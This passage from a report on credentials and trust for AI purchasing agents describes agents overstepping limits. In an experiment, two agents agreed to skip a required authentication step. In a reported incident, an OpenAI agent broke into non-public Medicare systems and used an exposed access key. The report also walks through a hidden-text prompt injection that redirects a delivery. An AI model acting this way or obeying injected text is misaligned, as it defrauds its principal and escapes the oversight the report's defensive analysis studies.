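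An indeterminate result can also mean that an expected credential is missing or that the supplier's software doesn't know how to check one. Jiang and colleagues think the most dangerous default is to silently ignore an unfamiliar credential. If agent-31 sent an unfamiliar insurance certificate with its order, the supplier's software would have to record the certificate as indeterminate and take it into account.

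The supplier then combines the results and decides whether to allow the request, deny it, allow it with restrictions, ask for more evidence or hold it for review. It may set its own policy, but it must not treat an indeterminate or out-of-date result as valid. It also must not allow a high-risk request by default if any result is indeterminate.

If the status server were down, the supplier could still answer a question about prices. It might accept a €40 order if the agent paid in advance. An order for €3,800 on credit is riskier, so the supplier could ask agent-31 for a recent signed copy of the status list or hold the order until the server was working again. If the seals weren't due to leave until the next day, a short wait would do little harm.

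The draft also guards against credentials being removed in transit. An agent's request may include an OAuth token, a certificate and a presentation in different parts of the message, and someone between the sender and receiver could remove the strongest of them. Jiang and colleagues therefore have the sender sign a hash of the complete list of credentials, so the receiver can tell whether a missing credential was removed or never sent. Agent-31's signature on its presentation already protects the two credentials inside, but not anything it sends separately.

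Jiang and colleagues don't specify a data format or a language for writing policies, so two suppliers could both follow the draft and still treat the same order differently. This difference seems reasonable, because a supplier of €40 gaskets can tolerate more mistakes than a supplier of €40,000 pumps.

### Language models as verifiers

Ordinary code can carry out nearly all of this procedure, but Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues left it to language models, partly because a model can interpret claims written in everyday language. They built two security domains, each representing an organisation and containing two agents. The agents in one domain used LangChain and those in the other used AutoGen, both software frameworks for agents.

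A system prompt described each agent's role and the steps to follow. The model decided when to call the signing and checking tools, and it passed every document between the tools and the other agent. Nothing in the surrounding code forced it to complete the steps.

The experiment covered three processes:

| Process | What the agents had to do | Runs per model | How often GPT-4.1 finished |
|---|---|---|---|
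| Within the LangChain domain | Authenticate each other, after which one issues the other a credential | 100 | Low completion rate |
| Within the AutoGen domain | The same | 100 | Nearly always |
| Between the two domains | Authenticate each other with credentials they already have | 10 | Nearly always |

Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues refer to five OpenAI models but name four: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and a "mini" version of each. They set the models' temperature to zero to make their output as predictable as possible. Completion rates still varied widely between models and processes, and all the models had room for improvement.

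The result for GPT-4.1 is odd because the agents in the two domains had almost identical prompts. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues attribute part of the difference to how each framework connected the tools to the model. The good result between the domains is weak evidence because it comes from only ten runs per model. A procedure that failed one time in five would still succeed in all ten runs about 11% of the time.

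Some agents failed to retain data they had received and requested it again. Others authenticated each other successfully but then waited indefinitely instead of moving on to the credential. Sometimes the two agents were at different steps of the exchange, so their messages arrived in the wrong order. Some checks failed because the software couldn't retrieve a schema that a credential referred to, which wasn't the model's fault.

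In several cases, the models damaged the credentials by leaving out required fields or misspelling attribute names. They had no reason to change anything, but a language model passes on a document by writing it out again, and one wrong letter makes the signature invalid. Some agents responded to these errors by encouraging the other side to try again, without being told to.

This copying was also slow and expensive. Each credential went through a model several times, and such formatted data uses far more tokens (the units of text that models process) than ordinary prose. Looking up DIDs and running the tools took less than 1% of the total time.

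A damaged credential is mainly a nuisance, because the signature check catches it and the transaction stops. A more serious failure occurred in one run, when an agent failed to authenticate itself and both agents agreed that authenticating only the other one was enough. The issuing agent then went ahead with the credential, even though the system prompt required both agents to authenticate.

This was the only security-critical incident in at least 840 runs, which is too few to estimate a rate. The experiment also didn't include an attacker trying to persuade the agents to skip a step. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues had listed flexibility as an advantage of using prompts, such as authenticating only one side when the situation allowed it. The two agents did that without permission. In W3C's threat model, this is an expansion of authority, in which software acting for someone decides more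 than that party intended.

Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues call the practical use of their design "at least questionable". But they caution that the results depend heavily on their implementation and don't show that language models are fundamentally unsuited to running security procedures. OpenAI released all four models in 2024 or the first half of 2025, and newer models would probably make fewer copying errors and lose their place less often.

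The main weakness of having a model check credentials is that it could skip a check, and better models wouldn't remove that weakness. As Otsuka and colleagues point out, an agent can give different outputs for identical inputs, so even a thousand correct runs don't guarantee that the next one will be correct. A model can also be persuaded to leave out a step, whereas ordinary code can't, though it can have bugs.

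### Dividing the work

Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues plan to move the routing of credentials and presentations out of the model and into ordinary code. The model would still start conversations, decide whether to share its credentials under the owner's privacy rules, and interpret the other agent's claims.

When agent-31's presentation arrived, the supplier's software could store it and give the model only a short reference, such as "presentation 17". The model could then request a check without rewriting the presentation, which would prevent the copying errors. The model could still skip the check, so the ordering system should also refuse to release any goods until the verification code has recorded a success, whatever the model has agreed with the other agent.

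Code can also handle many claims about an agent's abilities. In an example credential from Xu and colleagues, an issuer certifies that an agent scored 0.785 out of 1 on AgentBench, a set of tests for agents, and 0.75 on the web-shopping part. A supplier could require a score of at least 0.7. A program can't apply such a rule to a reference letter that describes the agent as "careful with technical specifications", but a language model can read the letter and judge whether it is relevant.

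Reading the letter also exposes the model to someone else's text, which might contain hidden instructions. The supplier can limit that risk by letting the model refuse an order or hold it for a human to review, but never approve one that the code has rejected.

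## Why is a valid credential not enough?

By Tuesday lunchtime, agent-31's credentials have passed every check that the supplier's software can make. An employee might reason as follows:

1. The business register and the pump maker really signed these credentials.
2. The sender controls the key that the spending credential names.
3. The pump maker is a real company, and it authorised this agent to buy.
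4. Therefore, the agent is safe to deal with.

The checks give good evidence for the first three statements, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. It also requires these premises:

- The claims in the credentials are true, and were not just true on the day of signing.
- The pump maker is honest and intends to pay.
- The agent is following the pump maker's instructions and nobody else's.
- The pump maker wants what it has permitted.
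- The agent still behaves as it did when the issuer signed.

A signature proves none of these, and each can fail while the others hold.

### False and outdated claims

Suppose a court puts the pump maker into liquidation on Tuesday, and the business register hears about it on Friday. The register's credential is unaltered and unrevoked all week, but for three days it gives the supplier false information about its customer. A status list can't show the change until somebody tells the issuer.

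Claims also go out of date at different speeds. A company may keep its legal name for decades, but a claim that a human reviews every order over €1,000 could become false as soon as the reviewer goes on holiday.

Other claims have no independent source. In the Agent2Agent protocol, an agent publishes a card that lists its skills, operator and login requirements. The operator can sign the card, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that no third party confirms its contents, so a malicious operator can publish whatever it likes.

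### A dishonest principal

In long-firm fraud, a company pays promptly for a few small orders, obtains credit for a large one and disappears with the goods. A fraudster could do the same through an AI agent without forging anything. The company would be on the register, and the agent would represent it with a genuine €5,000 grant of authority. The supplier would still need a credit check or payment in advance.

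Ratings from other suppliers might help, but a dishonest principal can fake those too. Otsuka and colleagues warn that one agent identity can run as hundreds of simultaneous copies to inflate its standing in a reputation system. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. A fraudster with agents needs only enough computing power and doesn't have to recruit human accomplices.

### Prompt injection with valid credentials

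An honest pump maker's agent can still be tricked into helping a thief. Agent-31 opens a page in an online parts catalogue to check the dimensions of a shaft seal. A thief has added a sentence to the page, in white letters on a white background, telling purchasing software that the customer's goods entrance is closed this week and that deliveries should go to a storage unit across town. A human reader wouldn't see the sentence, but the language model receives it along with the dimensions and treats it as a real notice. Agent-31 orders €3,800 worth of seals for delivery to the storage unit.

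| Check | Result | Why the injection makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Issuers' signatures | Valid | The thief hasn't touched the credentials |
| Proof of possession | Valid | Agent-31's own wallet signed the supplier's challenge |
| Dates and revocation | In date and not revoked | The pump maker doesn't know that anything is wrong |
| Grant and order | €3,800 is within the €5,000 limit | The credential contains no delivery address |
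| Wallet's running total | Within the limit | The wallet adds up prices and ignores addresses |
| Remote attestation, if the agent has it | The expected program is running | The thief changed the program's input, not the program |

The supplier sends the seals to the thief and the invoice to the pump maker. A phone call to confirm the address would have exposed the theft, but a busy supplier might make that call only for a customer's first order.

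Otsuka and colleagues call it puppeteering when someone else takes control of an agent. They note that identity systems cannot detect this change, so nothing prompts the issuer to revoke the credential. Puppeteering is also an example of what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program with real authority that an outsider tricks into misusing it.

Attackers succeed often enough for this to matter. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025), Anthropic tested an agent that operates a web browser on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without special safeguards and 11.2% with them. Three months later, *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* (2025) reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, against an attacker that adapted its methods. The tests were different, so the figures don't measure the improvement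 exactly.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which people made 1.8 million attempts to manipulate 22 agents. More than 60,000 attempts, or about 3%, succeeded. In follow-up tests, nearly all the agents broke most of the tested rules within 10 to 100 attempts. These results are at least a year old, and current models probably resist better, but an attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need a high success rate. If each malicious page had an independent 1% chance of taking over agent-31, the chance that at least one of 50 pages would succeed is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

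The pump maker could have prevented this theft by including its delivery address in the spending credential. The supplier's software would then have rejected the order when comparing it with the grant. Limits like this are a credential's most useful defense against injection, but the pump maker has to think of each one in advance, and a thief can exploit any that it missed.

### Permitted but unwanted

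An agent can also make a mistake with a credential that nobody has stolen. Suppose the purchasing manager wants seals for pumps that handle hot oil. Agent-31 orders cheaper seals of the right size, but they are made of a rubber that hardens at the oil's temperature. The order is within the grant, because the manager authorised spending on parts and didn't specify the material.

The supplier is safe enough here because it has a valid order and will probably be paid, while the pump maker bears the loss. In long-firm fraud, the supplier bears the loss. Whether an agent is safe to deal with therefore depends on whose risk is being considered, and a supplier has less reason than the pump maker to worry about the agent's judgement.

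Software can check some of an agent's behaviour as it happens. Otsuka and colleagues describe a policy language called MAPL, which sets out the tools an agent may use, in what order and under what conditions. Checkpoints at each tool compare every proposed action with the policy and block violations. Another proposal, Agent Behavioral Contracts, attaches such rules to the agent's identity record, and breaking one can trigger an automatic shutdown. Either could stop agent-31 from buying from a banned supplier, but not from buying the wrong seals unless someone had written a rule about the rubber. An agent that pursued the wrong goal while obeying every rule would pass all the checks.

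### Behaviour after the signature

Updating an agent's model or editing its prompt can make its credential inaccurate, but the agent can also change when nobody does either. By Thursday, agent-31 has three days of catalogue pages and sales emails in its memory. If a supplier has called itself "preferred" in every message, the agent might order more from it. Otsuka and colleagues say that the same model can behave differently depending on its context, instructions and history, so an assessment at enrolment is always incomplete.

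One response is to keep assessing the agent and tell verifiers quickly when something looks wrong. The Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol (CAEP) lets an identity provider alert subscribed services as soon as it withdraws access or detects a suspicious change. This is faster than waiting for each supplier to download a new status list. But the supplier has to subscribe, which is unlikely if it has never dealt with the pump maker. The provider also has to notice the problem, and in the catalogue theft the first sign might be the missing seals.

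### Certifying behaviour

If the supplier cares how the agent behaves, an issuer could examine the agent and certify that too. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues propose certificates for an agent's operation, behaviour and properties. They suggest several claims that such certificates might contain, along with others that would be hard or impossible to certify:

| Claim | Why someone might want it | Main difficulty |
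|---|---|---|
| Which tools the agent can use | Some tools could make an agent more reliable, such as ones that hold it to its commitments | The owner can add or remove tools later |
| How capable it is, including changes since training | Stronger agents may find it easier to manipulate weaker ones | The certifier would probably need the agent's logs, which may be private |
| How far it may act without human approval | Regular human review could make it more trustworthy | Review does not always improve results |
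| How it handles sensitive information | Deleting secrets after use could make some negotiations possible | The certifier must confirm that the agent really deletes them |
| Whether it has dealt with a particular other agent | The other agent might be a competitor's | Checking may be impractical or invasive |
| Whether it will ever break a safety rule | This is what most people would like to know | Useful limits on this may be beyond current science |

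The claims that are easier to certify describe how an agent is set up, and the hardest is a prediction of what it will do. A certifier can inspect agent-31's list of tools and confirm that it can place orders but can't make bank transfers. This is useful to know because injected text can't make the agent use a tool it doesn't have. But to certify that the agent will never send an order to the wrong address, the certifier would have to anticipate every page the agent might read.

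Chan and colleagues say a certificate should, at minimum, contain only claims about what it is feasible to know. Otherwise it could create a false sense of security. A supplier that saw "certified safe" next to an order might skip the phone call about the delivery address, which would leave it worse off than if there were no certificate. The certifier could also be incompetent or fail to do the checks.

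They leave open who should make each claim, how to verify it and when to revoke it. A claim about future behaviour could become less reliable the longer the agent operates. They suggest that an auditor could instead certify a past event, such as an attacker injecting instructions into an agent, to help the victim undo the resulting action. This seems more achievable than predicting an agent's conduct, because the auditor can examine what the agent read. The hidden sentence in the catalogue would be useful evidence for the pump maker in a dispute over the invoice.

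Certification could still improve behaviour indirectly. If enough suppliers preferred agents with certain safeguards, developers would have a commercial reason to add them. Chan and colleagues expect more demand in government and in regulated areas such as health than elsewhere.

Sometimes it is easier to check an agent's work than to check the agent itself. Chan and colleagues give the example of a customer who doesn't know how reliable a programming agent is in general but can test the code it delivers. Similarly, the supplier can learn more about this transaction by comparing the order with the pump maker's usual business and confirming the address than it could from a certificate of good character.

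### Intent and accountability

Otsuka and colleagues identify five gaps that they think no current technology or regulation closes. The gaps concern an agent's intent, accountability when agents delegate to other agents, the integrity of an agent's identity, the enforcement of rules on agents, and the resources needed to check all of this at scale.

The gap in intent is that a correct proof of permission doesn't show that an agent is acting for a proper purpose. In one example, an attacker uses prompt injection to make an agent steal data from a database. A trusted execution environment runs the agent exactly as loaded, and a zero-knowledge proof correctly shows that the agent had permission to read the database. Every component works as designed, but none was built to check why the agent acted.

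Cryptography probably can't prove intent, so institutions and human oversight will have to take over at that point. Employers can't verify the intentions of human buyers either, and they manage with spending limits, second signatures and audits. The scale is different with agents, though, because one sentence in a popular catalogue could redirect orders from thousands of them in a morning, while a dishonest salesperson has to win over buyers one at a time.

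A gap in accountability opens when work passes between companies. Agent-31 might hire a price-comparison agent from a second company, which might use a data agent from a third. No standard ensures that the three companies' logs are consistent or even in compatible formats. Visibility is also poor inside organisations. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Gravitee, a software company, in which only 24.4% of organisations reported full visibility into communications between agents. Organisations expressed 82% confidence in their ability to govern their agents, but on average they actively monitored or secured only 47.1% of them.

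Otsuka and colleagues seem to overstate the problem when they conclude that multi-agent systems will be "fundamentally unaccountable" until every grant in a chain carries cryptographic proof of its origin. Long before digital signatures, courts used contracts, invoices and witnesses to assign responsibility along chains of contractors. The supplier can hold the pump maker to an order without knowing which data agent contributed to it. Missing proof does make disputes slower and more expensive, which is a serious problem when legal fees exceed the €3,800 value of the order.

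### What binding is for

A defender of identity binding could accept all of this and reply that binding isn't meant to predict conduct. Chan and colleagues describe it as a way to hold someone accountable, make recourse easier if an agent causes harm, and help existing laws apply. They compare it to ride-sharing companies' identity checks on drivers. These checks can't show how someone will drive, but they make passengers more willing to get into the car.

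The supplier's position can be written as a simple formula. Let *p* be the chance that an order goes wrong, *L* the loss if it does, and *r* the share of that loss that the supplier can recover. Its expected loss is then

*p* × *L* × (1 − *r*).

Suppose *p* is 2% and *L* is €3,800. If the supplier can't identify who sent the order, *r* is zero and the expected loss is €76. If it can identify the pump maker and expects to recover 80%, the expected loss falls to €15.20, although the agent is no more reliable than before. These invented numbers show how a credential can make a transaction worthwhile without providing any evidence about the agent's behaviour.

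Binding can also lower *p* through deterrence. A pump maker that must pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to supervise the agent, set narrow limits and choose a model that resists prompt injection. People may also be less willing to use an agent for fraud if they know that others can trace it to them.

These benefits depend on who the principal is. If it is a shell company with €100 in the bank, the supplier can identify its debtor and still recover almost nothing. In the catalogue theft, the credential identifies the pump maker, which is a victim, but not the thief who wrote the hidden sentence. The threat of an invoice gives the pump maker a reason to be careful but doesn't deter the thief.

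A supplier or principal therefore needs a way to stop bad actions as well as assign blame for them. Chan and colleagues propose oversight layers, which monitor an agent and let a person or trusted program step in. For example, the pump maker could hold any order with a new delivery address until the purchasing manager approved it. The record of that approval would also help decide who was responsible if the address was wrong.

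### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an experimental OpenAI agent gained access to non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government portal for figures on medical spending. There is no sign that an outsider had manipulated the agent, and its task was harmless. OpenAI had asked it to find out how much the government spends per head on skin medicines in communities across the state of Victoria, according to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026).

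The agent was supposed to use published statistics. When it had trouble finding them, it discovered a way into the service, ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its handling of the incident.

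Some of the details are uncertain. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived code from the site and found that it directed visitors to a guest entrance that required no login, so the agent may not have needed to hack anything. However, the article appeared three days before OpenAI's fuller statement, and although a guest entrance explains how the agent got in without a password, it does not obviously explain how the agent ran commands. OpenAI's accounts also differ. Its first notice to the government, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), reported no evidence of access to credentials, but its later statement lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved.

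By these accounts the agent needed no verifiable credential to enter, so the effect of one can only be inferred. If the agent had carried a credential that truthfully named OpenAI as its principal and public research as its purpose, the portal would have had little reason to turn it away, because the portal existed to give statistics to the public. According to OpenAI's notice, the agent sent its instructions through the public reporting interface, and an agent with a credential could have done the same. The credential would probably not have prevented the breach, but fixing the server or blocking the agent's live internet access could have.

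Credentials might have helped more at another site that OpenAI's review identified, a Victorian health agency's reporting system. Gibson reports that OpenAI agents found an exposed access key and used it to query the system. If the system had required proof of possession of a private key, a copied credential alone would have been useless, but an exposed private key would have caused the same problem.

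The case for attribution is stronger because the government took so long to learn what had happened. Information Age reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff first looked at the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

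If the agent had signed its requests with a key linked to OpenAI, Services Australia could have contacted the company in June, but only if it had noticed the activity. The timeline contains no sign that it did so before the email. OpenAI also knew about the incident for at least 29 of the 83 days without telling the agency. A legal duty to report might have shortened that delay, but a credential would not have.

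Signed requests would have more clearly helped outside researchers. Martin describes work by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, which found that agents had used real attack techniques against other websites in May and June. Transluce used public records to link these agents to groups that others had already attributed to OpenAI, and published its analysis in September. Signed requests would have made that link much easier to establish, but OpenAI would have had to give credentials to agents it was still training and testing, and a voluntary scheme could easily leave those agents out.

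The Australian government has since concentrated on the developer's duties. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* covers reporting obligations, criminal offences and incentives for safe development. The government accepted all 18 of its recommendations in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), one recommendation is that the government "consider" mandatory reporting within a time limit, and the review also includes options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) describes mandatory reporting as already decided. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the government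 plans "significant penalties".

Penalties deter a developer only if someone can trace the agent back to that developer. In this case, the government learned of the breach because OpenAI reported itself. A developer that expected a large fine and believed nobody else could trace its agents would have a reason to keep quiet. Signed requests would weaken that reason, because the victim's logs would already contain the evidence.

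## How does a verifier decide which issuers to trust?

Before the supplier accepts agent-31's order, the supplier's software checks that the business register is on a list of accepted issuers. Someone had to add the register to that list, perhaps without ever having dealt with it. The register's name isn't enough to identify it, because a fraudster could create `did:example:business-register` and sign a company credential with it.

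### Four questions about an issuer

The supplier has four things to find out:

1. Is this the issuer's key?
2. Is the issuer entitled to make this kind of claim?
3. Does it check the facts before it signs?
4. Who answers for the loss if the claim is wrong?

A good answer to one of these questions doesn't imply a good answer to the others. The business register is entitled to certify the pump maker's legal name, but not that agent-31 resists prompt injection. A register with full legal authority might still record whatever a company's founders submit without checking it. Another might check every document but owe nothing to a supplier that relied on a false entry.

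Cryptography can establish only whether a key belongs to the issuer, and only if the verifier starts from a root of trust, a key or institution it accepts without further proof. Suppose the company credential was signed with the key *k*₁. To check that *k*₁ belongs to the register, the supplier uses a statement signed with *k*₂, which belongs to a ministry. To check *k*₂, it uses a statement signed with *k*₃. If all the signatures are valid, the supplier knows that *k*₁ belongs to the register, provided that *k*₃ is genuine and each signer told the truth about the next key. Verifying *k*₃ with another signature would require another key, which would also have to be checked, so the supplier has to get *k*₃ in some other way, for example with the software it installs.

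### Do decentralized identifiers remove the need for authorities?

Some advocates of DIDs think agents can do without trusted authorities. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, argue that central registration is a poor fit for agents, which are copied and deleted at machine speed on platforms that don't trust one another. They prefer self-certifying identifiers, which a program derives from a public key without a registrar. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues also consider it an advantage that an agent can replace its keys without a certificate authority.

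Control of a key doesn't show that the identifier `did:example:pumpmaker` belongs to a registered company. In the design by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues, agents from different organisations can rely on each other's credentials only if each verifier recognises the issuer and trusts it on the claims in question. They call this "organizational trust", because the verifier expects the issuer to act honestly whatever software it uses.

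Ramil and colleagues try to rely less on issuers. They point out that an attacker who compromises an issuer can have it vouch for a swapped model, so they compare the agent's behaviour with its declared model instead. This comparison might expose the swap, but it wouldn't identify who should pay the supplier's invoice. To establish that, their framework links the agent to a human owner, who still logs in through existing systems such as OAuth.

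A ledger also has someone in charge of it. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues envisage a ledger that the participating organisations govern together, but the Canadian province of British Columbia operated the one in their prototype. Neither organisation in the prototype ran any part of the ledger or had a say in its rules. This did no harm in an experiment, but a company that stored its keys there in production would want to know who could change the rules or shut the ledger down. DIDs decentralise control over keys, but someone must still vouch for the claims.

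### Seven ways to choose issuers

A verifier can choose issuers itself or rely on someone else's choice:

| Method | Who admits an issuer | How an issuer loses its place | How it works across borders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier's own list | The verifier | The verifier deletes it | The verifier has to research every foreign issuer |
| Root programme | A software maker, such as a browser company | A software update removes its key | The same list applies almost everywhere |
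| EU trusted list | A national supervisory body, after an audit | The body withdraws its qualified status | Every EU country accepts it, but other countries need not |
| Trust registry | The authority behind the registry | The authority changes the entry | One authority can recognise another |
| Federation | The operator, or a member with permission to admit others | The body that admitted it stops signing statements about it | Members in different countries share a trust anchor |
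| Shared ledger | Whoever may write to it under its rules | A new entry records the end of its status | Anyone can read it, but an entry may have no legal effect |
| Reputation | Nobody | Its score falls | It depends on whether the score includes foreign records |

A company's own list works well for a few regular customers, because somebody there knows why each issuer is on it. *AGTP Binding to the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI and vLEI)* (Hood, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, describes three levels of verification, the lowest of which is the verifier's own process for taking on a business customer. Keeping its own list takes a company more work when its customers are strangers. If 10,000 suppliers each had to assess 200 business registers, they would make two million decisions. With a shared list, one organisation assesses the 200 registers and each supplier decides only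 whether to trust that organisation.

Browsers already use shared lists. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each run a root programme, through which they decide which certificate authorities their software accepts and require those authorities to pass regular audits. A maker of ordering software could do the same for issuers of agent credentials. But a browser list mostly gives an authority general permission to certify websites, while the supplier would need to accept the business register for company names and a different issuer for security audits. Root programmes also don't compensate users who lose money because of a false certificate.

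### Trusted lists under EU law

Under the EU's eIDAS regulation, governments decide which issuers to admit. A company that issues electronic signatures or certified statements about people and businesses can apply for "qualified" status. An accredited auditor examines the company, a national supervisory body decides, and the country publishes the result in a signed list. The audits repeat at least every two years. The list specifies which services each company is qualified to offer, so a verifier's software can check whether an issuer is entitled to make a particular kind of claim.

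The regulation also makes a provider liable for damage it causes by breaking its duties intentionally or negligently, and a qualified provider has to prove that it was not at fault. The other six methods are normally less clear about who is liable. The supplier could still bear the loss if a provider followed every rule and made an honest mistake.

Otsuka and colleagues note that the digital wallets in the revised regulation, eIDAS 2.0, are for citizens, not agents. The European Commission's *Establishment of European Business Wallets* (2025) proposes a separate system for companies. A company could use its wallet to prove its identity, sign documents and delegate legal authority, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *European business wallets* explains. The pump maker could use the delegation function to appoint its purchasing manager in a form that suppliers in other EU countries could check. According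 to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes feedback period on regulation*, wallet owners would have a European Unique Identifier where one is available, and a European Digital Directory would list them.

The proposal is not yet law. BILL's *Establishment of European Business Wallets*, an automated legislative tracker, listed it as still under negotiation between the Parliament and the Council on 21 October 2026. EU leaders have asked for an agreement before the end of the year. EU governments want to make it harder to become a wallet provider and to give authorities up to 60 days, instead of 30, to review each application, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes for digital wallets to streamline cross-border business verification*. At least one national delegation has doubted that a separate law is needed. Its comments in the Council of the EU's *European Business Wallets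 (Presidency compromise text ST 5938/26)* (2026) call the relationship with eIDAS "unclear and legally inconsistent" and suggest that eIDAS could cover companies more fully.

### Trust registries

A trust registry is a maintained list of which issuers are recognised, and for which kinds of claim. O'Donnell, Kesselman and Reed (2026), in *Trust Registry Query Protocol (TRQP) v2.0*, define a common way to query one. The supplier's query about the business register might look like this:

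```json
{
  "authority_id": "did:example:commerce-ministry",
  "entity_id": "did:example:business-register",
  "action": "issue",
  "resource": "CompanyCredential",
  "context": { "time": "2026-12-08T09:00:00Z" }
}
```

The software checks whether the ministry had authorised the register to issue company credentials as of Tuesday morning. A yes establishes that the register is entitled to make the claim, but only for a supplier that accepts the ministry's authority. In O'Donnell and colleagues' protocol, almost anyone can be an authority, including companies, churches and online communities, provided that the people in their ecosystem recognise them. The protocol doesn't set a standard for how carefully an issuer must check its facts, but an authority can set one in its published rules.

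A second type of query, useful for foreign issuers, checks whether one authority recognises another as a peer, as France might recognise Germany for issuing passports. A French supplier could ask a French authority whether it recognises its German counterpart, then ask the German authority about the German register. Recognition can be one-way. If France recognises Germany and Germany recognises a third country, the supplier shouldn't assume that France recognises the third country.

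The protocol works alongside existing lists. Ayra, a network that connects different trust systems, presents it as a bridge between those lists. The current version leaves out queries about delegation, so a supplier can use it to check the register but not to confirm that the purchasing manager appointed agent-31.

Other developers are building registries specifically for agents. TRAIL Protocol's *Technical Whitepaper* (2026) describes `did:trail`, a draft DID method with its own issuers and registry. Accredited issuers would have to pass an audit under WebTrust or an ETSI standard, which certificate authorities already use. Credentials would need renewal every year, and issuers could revoke them within 24 hours.

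The whitepaper says that `did:trail` has no single root of trust and that the community can remove a dishonest issuer. But community voting is planned only for 2027, and the whitepaper names just one founding issuer, the German company TrailSign AI. Founding issuers must also be audited by TrailSign, whose founder, Hommrich (2026), created the protocol. As the whitepaper describes it, relying on `did:trail` would therefore mostly mean relying on TrailSign.

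### Federations

In a federation, members accept one another because they all answer to a common authority, the trust anchor. *OpenID Federation 1.0* (Hedberg, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a standard that became final in February 2026, sets out the technical rules. Each member publishes a signed statement about itself, and the body above it signs one confirming the member's keys. A verifier follows these statements upwards until it reaches a trust anchor it accepts.

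In the standard's example, a physics collaboration's wiki needs to check a login service at Umeå University in Sweden. The statements lead from the service to the university, then to the Swedish academic federation, and then to eduGAIN, which connects academic federations internationally, so the wiki needs no agreement with the university. Under South and colleagues' proposed delegation framework, two login providers can check each other's agents only if they have already agreed to recognise each other. A federation could provide that agreement for many providers at once.

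Shared membership is weak evidence of how a member behaves. Hedberg and colleagues state that trust based on a record of good performance is largely beyond the scope of their standard. The standard does provide for trust marks, which are signed statements that a member meets particular requirements. If the supplier trusted the auditor, it could learn something about how an issuer checks its facts from a trust mark for passing an annual audit.

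Federation software seems to work across countries. Jones, who co-wrote the standard, reports that people from nine countries tested nine implementations together in Amsterdam in February 2026. The tests checked whether the programs could communicate, so they provide little evidence about how well federations choose their members.

### Ledgers and reputation

A shared ledger can store a list of issuers that no single operator can quietly alter. Blerify's *Decentralized root of trust* describes such a list, which permanently records the dates when each issuer joined and left. A verifier can therefore accept a credential that an issuer signed while on the list, even if the issuer has since been removed.

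This is convenient if the issuer simply closed down, but risky if a thief stole its key. The thief can sign a credential today and date it last year. The dates on the ledger are reliable, but the signer chooses the date inside the credential. The supplier would need independent evidence of when the credential existed, such as a timestamp from another service. Hood avoids the problem by requiring the issuer to be accredited at the time of the check, but then every customer of an issuer that closes needs a new credential.

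A verifier can use reputation to judge how an issuer or agent has performed so far. Hommrich describes a trust score for `did:trail` that combines identity checks, track record, sources of information, consistent behaviour and statements from third parties. Hood suggests that credit bureaus such as Experian could score agents and link each agent to their existing records on the company behind it. This could help the supplier judge whether the pump maker will pay, which was its original worry.

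A good record may be out of date. Ramil and colleagues warn that an agent can earn a high reputation and then secretly change its model. An issuer's record can also mislead, especially if it is short. Suppose a supplier has investigated 200 credentials from one issuer and found them all correct. An issuer with a true error rate of 1.5% would produce such a record about 5% of the time (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A small supplier would need years to collect even 200 cases, so useful records of issuers would have to pool the experience of many verifiers.

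### Regulators and auditors as issuers

Ramil and colleagues give "a regulatory body or model auditor" as examples of issuers. The two would have to meet very different standards, because a regulator can make a claim true by signing it. If a financial regulator certifies that a payment company has a licence, it is reporting its own decision. The supplier needs to know that the regulator has authority over that activity and that the licence is still valid, but it doesn't need to check how the regulator knows.

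An auditor who certifies that agent-31 resists prompt injection is reporting on something the auditor doesn't control. The supplier would need to know what the auditor tested, on which version of the agent, and who paid for the audit. A developer that pays for its own audit can choose a lenient auditor. A regulator could reduce this problem by approving auditors and inspecting their work, as supervisors do under eIDAS. Even a careful audit would become less useful after a model update, so the credential should name the version tested and expire soon.

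A cloud company could also issue credentials. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a nonprofit that runs a worldwide system of company identifiers, considers this in its working paper *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026). The cloud company could certify which program is running and in which region, because it has that information first-hand. Alternatively, the business that uses the agent could collect and sign the information, or pay a specialist to do so. GLEIF thinks the most realistic option in the short term is for the business to sign, because cloud companies would first have to join GLEIF's governance system. The supplier would then have to rely on what the pump maker says about its own agent.

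### A chain from GLEIF to agent-31

GLEIF's system can connect an agent to a company without relying on a separate register for every country. It uses the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that identifies one organisation. Kech (2026), GLEIF's chief executive, reports in *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?* that more than 3.4 million organisations have one. A committee of public authorities from more than 50 jurisdictions oversees the system.

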